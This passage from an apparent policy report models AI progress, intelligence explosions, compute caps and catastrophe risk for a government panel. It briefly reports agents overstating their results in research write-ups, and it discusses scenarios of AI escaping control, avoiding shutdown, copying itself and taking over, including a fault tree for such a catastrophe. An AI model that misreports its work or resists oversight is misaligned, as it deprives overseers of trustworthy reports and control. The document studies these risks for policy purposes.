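L_min is the error that no model could remove, because people's words are partly unpredictable. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11 percent of the remaining error above L_min. Developers find a and b by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to the results, so they can estimate the error of a very expensive run before paying for it. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive, at least over a limited range, though they also cite cases in which simple ones break down.

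The error that a scaling law predicts is the log-perplexity that Pachocki wants to use for capability ceilings. A panel could use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a log-perplexity of 0.70, where he expects new abilities to start appearing. The estimate would not show whether that model could run a company's research or help someone make a pathogen.

The panel would then need to translate prediction error or effective compute into performance on tasks. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, AI will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several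 months by mid-2028.

Such measures are easier to project than to interpret. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares METR's measure to a machine's mean time between failures. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's test would have an infinite score, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. The choice of scale can also change the shape of a trend. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate, but Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

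The pace of AI progress depends on how ability scales with effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, progress is steady if each equal step in ability takes ten times more of it, but exponential if ability grows in proportion to it. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet say which is right. A panel could avoid part of the problem by reporting dates for particular tasks, such as finishing a month of software work without help, instead of an overall intelligence score.

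### When AI does the research

The table above treats algorithmic progress as a trend that continues by itself. In fact A grows because researchers work on it, and AI now does part of that work. Economists who study innovation have an equation for this, which Ord and Chan and colleagues both adapt:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ says how much additional researchers help, and β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

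growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If L stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises, because each improvement makes the next one harder. Many fields have kept a steady pace only by adding researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The labor available is the compute that runs the AI researchers multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it, so L = C × A, and

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

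With compute held constant, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with a threshold of 1. They take estimates of r from an earlier study of three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, and use the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. The steady and fading cases in the table use invented values of λ and β for comparison.

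| Case | λ | β | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (Chan and colleagues) | 1.40 | 1.01 | 4.5 months | About 2 weeks | 17 months |
| Steady | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| Fading | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 14 months | 75 months |

A grows 512-fold in every case. In the accelerating case, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

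This calculation has attracted attention partly because of who signed the paper. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the more than 20 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is possible, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

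The estimates of r are the weakest part. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three research areas extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate one another's efforts. Ord's version of the equation limits λ to 1 for that reason. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would put r just below the dividing line of 1. But past data probably pin down the ratio of λ to β better than either value alone, so a lower λ would come with a lower β, and progress could still accelerate, though more slowly.

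Chan and colleagues suggest that estimates of r may be too high because the data come from years in which compute grew very fast, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. They say that r would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly. Compute would be fixed or growing slowly on every restricted path, so a panel could not simply apply today's estimates of r to a world with a cap. Most studies also make choices that bias the estimates downward. They count gains in pretraining but not in later stages of training, and they treat a more capable researcher as worth no more than several mediocre ones.

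The equation also assumes that improvements feed back immediately. In practice, an AI system can help build its successor only after developers have finished training it, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He shows that if the generation time has a minimum, however short, growth can accelerate but cannot become infinite by a fixed date, although it does in simpler models. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the cycles get shorter, then continue exponentially at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off at some limit.

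Some of the rules in the previous section directly limit how short the generation time can be. Anthropic's 14-day wait sets a short minimum, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would set a longer one. A model of AI progress must include generation time to represent these rules differently from a limit on chips. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times.

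### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent in March, with people supervising only at a high level. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is not independent. The increase itself is hard to doubt, since Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

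However, the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would still take as long as before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to OpenAI's report as described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan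 casi la* (2026).

New ideas have come mostly from people, though this has started to change. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited all the ideas they named to people.

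Two outside tests went further by having AI do the whole job. In one, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents' best effort reached 15 percent of the human method's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. The test goes out of date quickly, because newer models learn about the published method in training and can no longer discover it.

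AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with looser goals. Researchers gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The agents' own reviews found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets. The test covered only two papers, and it may have been somewhat unfair to the agents because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

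Agents do much better when a computer can check the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out Luna's post-training from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is research work, but its steps are familiar and it is easy to test whether the model improved. The contrast between this result and the rejected papers fits OpenAI's own data, in which agents succeed most often at well-defined work.

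The best single estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi quoted earlier, summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI, less than a year away.

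A doubling is a large change, but it does not show whether r is above or below 1. Even if r is 0.8, progress speeds up for a while as AI takes over more of the work, then slows once AI does all of it. Ord points out that, in general, nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will explode. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives a panel good reason to include the feedback in every path, though it is a poor basis for assigning the feedback a fixed strength.

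### Other routes to stronger AI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organizations of people. The routes are research done by AI, scaling up existing designs, finding a new design, and combining many AI systems that work together. All four could happen at once, and each faces different obstacles.

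Scaling needs money, chips, electricity and data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Developers already reduce their dependence on this text by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers quickly, but in biology checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment. A research path could therefore produce AI that is superhuman at mathematics years before it produces AI that is superhuman at biology, and the panel would miss this if it treated capability as one number.

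Groups of AI systems depend on the compute used to run models, which a cap on training does not limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, even without further growth in spending. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. Even if a treaty stopped all larger training runs, today's best models would become cheap enough for almost anyone to use at a scale that only a few companies can now afford. A cap on training would therefore leave many of AI's benefits and some of its dangers in place.

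The same compute could also run AI researchers. OpenAI can generate around 10^13 tokens a day, according to Chan and colleagues, and in one test an AI agent used about 5 × 10^5 tokens on a day's research task. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. This estimate holds only if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, and more capable models may need more. A new design is the hardest route to model, because nobody can say when someone will find one or how much compute it will need.

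### Does a limit on compute also slow algorithms?

Anyone who proposes a limit on compute needs to know whether finding better algorithms takes large amounts of compute. If it does, a limit slows both C and A, and it could hold for decades. If researchers can find them with little compute, A keeps growing while C stands still, and the limit becomes ineffective within a few years.

Compute probably matters, since researchers test ideas by running experiments. The limited data that Chan and colleagues review suggest that AI research cannot set off an explosion through software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, as more compute became available and more researchers used agents. OpenAI names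 compute as a constraint that could matter more as others ease. It also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff, which suggests that they value compute and AI labor highly and that each can partly substitute for the other.

Some methods also work only at scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they use little. A value of A measured on frontier models would therefore overstate what the same methods could achieve under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. One defender of Plan A guesses that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale in some way like this. Few other claims in this debate would matter as much if they could be tested.

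Once AI does the research, compute also determines how many AI researchers can work. In the growth equation, halving the compute that runs them slows progress by a factor of 2^λ, which is 2.6 when λ is 1.40 and 1.7 when it is 0.8. A higher λ means that progress responds more strongly to extra research labor, which makes an explosion more likely but also makes limits on that compute more effective. Larsen's estimate that a tenfold cut would slow an explosion sixfold corresponds to a λ of about 0.8.

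On the other hand, researchers have predicted the behavior of large models from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could let software progress keep accelerating even if the world's stock of hardware stopped growing. But the gain may cancel out if experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, because more efficient methods also let developers train larger models, which need larger experiments.

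Capping only the size of single training runs could, as a side effect, speed up the search for methods that work just below the cap. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, a company with enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP could carry out a thousand experiments at the largest size allowed. It would no longer have to guess whether a method that works in a small run also works at the frontier, because its experiments would be as large as frontier runs. Limits on total research compute, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, would not have this effect.

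Some critics of Plan A believe the main danger comes from researchers with few chips. They expect the decisive idea to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Tens of thousands of people around the world might then be able to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and rules for giant data centers would have come too late. The critics want penalties for sharing new methods, which Plan A does not include.

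Plan A's supporters reply that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, by other means. Its consortium steers developers toward progress that comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, and public research removes much of the reward for finding a better method. Critics fairly respond to the last point that Google published the transformer openly and that much of the field's progress came from work shared freely. Researchers evidently did not need secrecy to motivate them. A third group prefers the variant of Plan A that limits the number of chips, and one of its advocates guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

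Barnett, also a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, thinks that limits on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse because people can't be made to forget a published method. He also notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. If someone trained a dangerous model once and copied it, governments would have to watch small clusters everywhere.

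Limits on research have weak points of their own, as Barnett acknowledges. Researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate, and governments may refuse to open classified programs to inspectors. AI that can do the research itself would make rules for human researchers much less useful.

What a cap achieves depends heavily on which view is right. In the earlier example of a 10^24 FLOP cap with open research, threefold yearly progress made up for a hundredfold difference in compute after about four years. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, the same gain would take just over a year. If a tenfold cut in research compute slowed ordinary algorithmic progress as much as Larsen thinks it would slow an explosion, the gain would take about 25 years (range roughly 15 to 34). Larsen did not make that claim about ordinary progress, so the 25-year figure is an illustration and not a forecast.

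On balance, the evidence suggests that limits on compute slow algorithmic progress but do not stop it. The evidence is stronger for limits on total research compute than for caps on single runs, and there is little evidence about entirely new designs. A panel should give every path that limits compute at least two versions, one in which algorithmic progress slows sharply and one in which it hardly slows.

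### Working without climate physics

A skeptic could object that this link is guesswork. Climate models build on physics that laboratories have tested for more than a century, and modelers can check them against past temperatures. AI has no equivalent. Scaling laws are curves fitted to data, and they cover only prediction error. The growth equation comes from economics, where growth rates are usually a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues concede that the equation may not hold at the speeds they discuss.

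*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. Experts who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so more data may not settle their disagreement. CSET thinks an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

These are strong reasons to distrust any single model, so a panel should not publish just one. It could instead have several teams run rival models on the same inputs, as climate modelers do: the same compute, rules and starting value of A, with A measured in the same way. The table lists some assumptions on which the models would differ.

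| Model | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor feedback | AI researchers can replace people and many experiments | AI labor grows many times over and algorithmic gains stay flat |
| Compute bottleneck | Experiments must grow with the largest training runs | Methods found in small runs keep working at full scale |
| Generation time | Each round of improvement takes a minimum time | Companies keep shortening the time between rounds |
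| Cheap new design | Small teams can find a method that needs little compute | Years of open small-scale research turn up nothing of the kind |

Researchers could test some of these assumptions directly. A company could give similar teams the same research problem and one, ten or a hundred units of compute, then compare how far each team got. This would provide evidence about the compute bottleneck within months. Companies have little reason to publish the results, because doing so would reveal how productive their research is. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor, which would at least give modelers better data than the number of people publishing papers.

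Even without such data, the comparison could help a government decide. A limit on total research compute would slow progress in every model in the table except the one with a new design that needs little compute, where the limit would have very little effect. A minister weighing the limit would know that the choice depends heavily on how likely such a design is, and could ask the panel to study that question in its next round of work.

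## From capability to risk

Even if a government knows that a research path will produce AI able to run a laboratory by 2032, it doesn't know whether to allow that research. The panel also has to estimate what people and AI systems would do with that ability, and how much good or harm would follow.

### The outcomes to estimate

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six commonly discussed dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin traces how a hazard leads to an event and then a consequence. In the CBRN case, the hazard is a model that can help make such a weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the capability a hazard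 rather than a harm because the same biological skill can serve medical research.

A comparison of research paths needs a slightly different list. It can combine weapons and cyberattacks under misuse, and report energy use next to compute, since energy use follows fairly directly from compute. It must add concentration of power and the benefits lost through delay, which lists of AI dangers usually omit. The table shows how the same cap on training could improve or worsen each outcome.

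| Outcome | What to estimate | How a cap could improve it | How a cap could worsen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Chance that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems | Weaker models, more time for safety research | Developers rush to use idle chips if the cap collapses |
| Misuse | Deaths and damage from AI-assisted attacks | Fewer people get powerful models | Work moves to secret projects, and defensive tools arrive later |
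| War between states | Chance of armed conflict over AI | Less fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead | Disputes over cheating, or attacks on suspected data centers |
| Concentration of power | Who controls the strongest AI and the chips | No company or state gains a decisive lead | Officials decide who may build AI |
| Lost benefits | Lives, income and knowledge forgone | Fewer accidents that set the field back | Cures and economic growth arrive later |

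The choice of enforcement also shifts harm from one row to another. Strict inspections make cheating harder, which lowers the risk of war, but they give the inspectors more power. Barnett and Scher's ratings show a similar trade-off between misuse and war.

The last row needs the same care as the others. Suppose, for illustration, that new models would prevent 500,000 deaths a year by speeding up medical research. A cap that delayed this entire benefit by three years would result in 1.5 million deaths that the models could have prevented. The actual number would probably be lower, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. These deaths are easy to leave out because nobody could identify which people died because of the delay.

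### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backward through the events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to assess nuclear power plants. Where several events must all happen, the tree has an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, it has an OR gate, and the analyst calculates the chance that at least one happens.

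Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew such a tree in 2016 for *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. The disaster is an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains the power to dominate humanity and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for the conditions because many of the probabilities are highly uncertain, so the numbers below are invented.

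| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| A self-improving AI could reach superintelligence | 0.8 |
| Someone builds such an AI by 2040 | 0.5 |
| Containment fails | 0.5 |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals | 0.9 |
| **Catastrophe (all six)** | **0.049** |

The 0.3 in the fourth row comes from a lower branch of the tree. Developers can build safety measures into the AI before launch and take others while it improves itself. In this example, the first set of measures fails with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6. If one working set is enough to keep the AI safe, the chance of failure is the chance that both fail, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both sets must work, the chance of failure is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 4.9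 to 13 percent. Barrett and Baum did not know which case is right, so they labeled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that analysts could give each version a probability. If the two versions were equally likely, the chance of catastrophe would be 8.9 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes account of the conditions above it. A company in a hurry is more likely to fail both at containing an AI and at giving it safe goals. If the chance of failing to give it safe goals were 0.6 instead of 0.3 once containment had failed, the total would double to 9.7 percent.

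The tree is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting catastrophe. A cap that cut the chance of anyone building a self-improving AI from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve the total, whatever the other five numbers were, as long as it didn't change them. But if the cap left a large stock of chips, and developers who broke it moved so fast that containment failed 90 percent of the time, the total would be 4.4 percent, almost as high as without the cap. The tree covers only one kind of disaster, so the panel would need separate trees for misuse and war.

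Probabilistic risk assessment extends this approach by estimating how severe each outcome would be as well as how likely. It became prominent during the Apollo space program, and nuclear and chemical engineers use it too. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the usual version does not suit AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its assessors never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

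Their adapted method has four main steps:

1. Assessors choose one feature of the AI system, such as a capability, a field of knowledge or its access to tools, and ask what harm becomes possible if that feature reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay the same.
2. They write scenarios that lead link by link from the feature to a harm. Some harms come from an AI doing an unwanted thing well, and others from it doing a wanted thing badly.
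3. They rate each scenario's severity on six levels and its likelihood in nine bands, estimating the chance of each link given the earlier ones.
4. They look up the combination in a table that gives a risk level from 0 to 9, and record their evidence and assumptions.

Again with invented numbers, if the chance that a dangerous capability exists were 0.5, the chance that someone then misused it 0.02, and the chance that the misuse then caused mass harm 0.1, the scenario would have a probability of one in a thousand.

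When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team keeps the highest well-supported estimate. The summary also reports the worst scenario for each group of features, so that milder ones do not dilute it. This caution makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it would distort a comparison of paths, because a path with one severe scenario could get the same score as a path with fifty. The method also assesses a particular AI system, so the panel would first have to describe the systems each path might produce.

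### Asking experts

The numbers in a tree for AI catastrophe mostly come from asking people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 as a smaller follow-up to its persuasion tournament. The institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The organizers chose people for their disagreement, so the results do not show how common either view is.

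The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side had to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change its mind the most.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
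| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap either.

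The groups' best shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and most advances in capability mattered less. The skeptics wanted demonstrations of harmful behavior, while the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research.

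The groups disagreed because they started with different views of how the world works. The skeptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with many steps. More evidence about compute or jobs would therefore have done little to reduce their disagreement.

The definition of catastrophe matters too. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years. AI rule over comfortable but powerless people would not count. The two groups came much closer on the broader question about the next 1,000 years, which included very low human well-being. Part of the apparent disagreement over AI may therefore be about timing and which futures are bad enough to count.

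*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can revise. The experts judged 24 risks over the next five years, both assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI's dangers and assuming that they took pragmatic ones, which is closer to the question governments face. Without new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 percent or more for 18 of the risks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment, and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

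These numbers are much higher than the skeptics' 0.12 percent partly because the threshold for catastrophe is lower. A risk counts as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are very different amounts of harm. The categories also overlap. If the 24 risks were separate and independent, a 5 percent chance for each would imply a 71 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, even with the new measures. Saeri and colleagues say the figures record what experts believe, not how often such events occur. Asking the same people about the same risks under two policies is still the right way to compare paths, though the panel should also ask for the overall chance of catastrophe.

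Risk estimates also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. Asked about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. The audience, which had chosen to attend, gave a mean of about 50 percent to a similar question before the event began. The researchers' mean was well above their median because a minority gave very high answers, so a panel that published only one of the two figures would give an incomplete picture. Estimates also go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median date researchers gave for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, between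 surveys in 2022 and 2023.

### Weighing growth against catastrophe

Even an agreed probability of catastrophe would not settle whether to accept the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk an imaginary planner who cares only about human welfare would accept in return for faster growth. They begin with a tree of four probabilities:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

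Here p1 is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p2 is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, and p3 is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. p4 is the chance that an AI with good goals cannot be corrected when circumstances change. If all four are 0.5, p(doom) is 19 percent. Halving p1, as a halt might do, halves p(doom). Halving p3 lowers p(doom) only to 16 percent, because an AI that starts with good goals can still go wrong later.

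Growiec and Prettner then need a way to compare extra wealth with survival. They use a standard formula for the value people get from consumption C:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The number θ measures risk aversion. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, without limit. When θ is above 1, the value of wealth has an upper limit. At θ = 1.5 that limit is 2 units, and people who are already well off are close to it, so they have little to gain from explosive growth and nearly everything to lose from extinction.

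In the main example, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year after an AI takeover, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Tolerated chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most studies of individual behavior support. They conclude that the planner would develop such AI only if it were almost completely safe. Even at θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

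The same formulas can compare the harm from delay with the harm from extinction risk. At θ = 1, postponing the growth explosion by a year is as bad for the planner as a 1.3 percent chance of immediate extinction. At θ = 1.5, it is as bad as a chance of about 0.01 percent. A year-long pause that cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would therefore be well worth it at θ = 1.5 but not at θ = 1. Two ministers who agreed on every fact about AI could still disagree about the pause if they used different values of θ.

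The results also depend on how far people's consumption is above the bare minimum, the level at which life is worth no more than death in the formula. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If the multiple were 100 instead, the tolerated risk at θ = 1.5 would rise from 0.28 percent to about 6 percent. Few readers would notice this assumption, but changing it weakens the claim that only almost perfectly safe AI is worth building.

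Other assumptions are also open to dispute. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a single parameter, θ, represents both risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption over time, and that nobody knows whether people's attitudes to their own gambles apply to the survival of humanity. They expect explosive growth only if AI takes over, because they think human decisions would otherwise slow the economy. Someone who thinks people can stay in charge and still enjoy most of the growth would reject this assumption. AI that cured diseases would make the gamble on AI more attractive, though Growiec and Prettner think misaligned AI is a far larger danger than the natural extinction risks that AI could remove.

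### What measurement can say now

Evaluators can at least examine existing systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their developers' control. It covered only one month, but it shows that competing companies will let one outside group assess them for the same risk.

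Anthropic rates the risks of its models in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's latest rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for AI that automates research stayed at "low", but Anthropic is less confident in it because models now score near the top of the tests meant to measure this ability. Anthropic also retroactively raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

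Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a rating. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's newer report and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to their safeguards and alignment training.

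METR's reason for its rating matters more to a panel than the rating itself. If the risk is low because capability is limited, the rating is little help in judging the risk on a path where capability rises quickly. If safeguards keep the risk low, the panel could ask whether they would scale with capability. Each rating should therefore be reported with the factor that keeps the risk low, so that modelers know when to stop relying on the rating.

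### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

The IPCC uses two separate scales to describe uncertainty. The likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to ordinary words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). Confidence is separate from probability, so a forecaster can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads but have very low confidence in a 50 percent estimate of AI catastrophe.

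IPCC authors normally give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding, and they note any exceptions. An AI panel that followed this rule could give almost no likelihoods for catastrophe. It could instead always state both likelihood and confidence, as in "extinction before 2100 is very unlikely (low confidence)", though many readers would ignore the confidence level.

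The likelihood words also fit catastrophe badly. A 20 percent chance of human extinction would count as "unlikely", which sounds reassuring. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from just under 1 percent to one in a trillion, and at θ = 1.5 Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept some risks in that range and refuse others. Wisakanto and colleagues' scale separates extremely rare events, but its top band runs from 10 to 50 percent, so a policy that cut a risk from 45 to 12 percent would not change the rating. A panel on AI would need narrow bands at both ends.

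### Whether AI catastrophe can have a probability

Critics of probabilities for AI catastrophe point out that the event has no precedent and no close analogy. Published estimates range widely. Growiec and Prettner list figures from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development. Nobody can score the estimates either. Forecasters face no penalty for wrongly predicting that humanity will survive, because no one would be left to impose it, and this may make forecasts on public platforms too optimistic. A single figure can also lose its context, as the climate scenario RCP8.5 did, when people report a survey's median as "experts say 5 percent".

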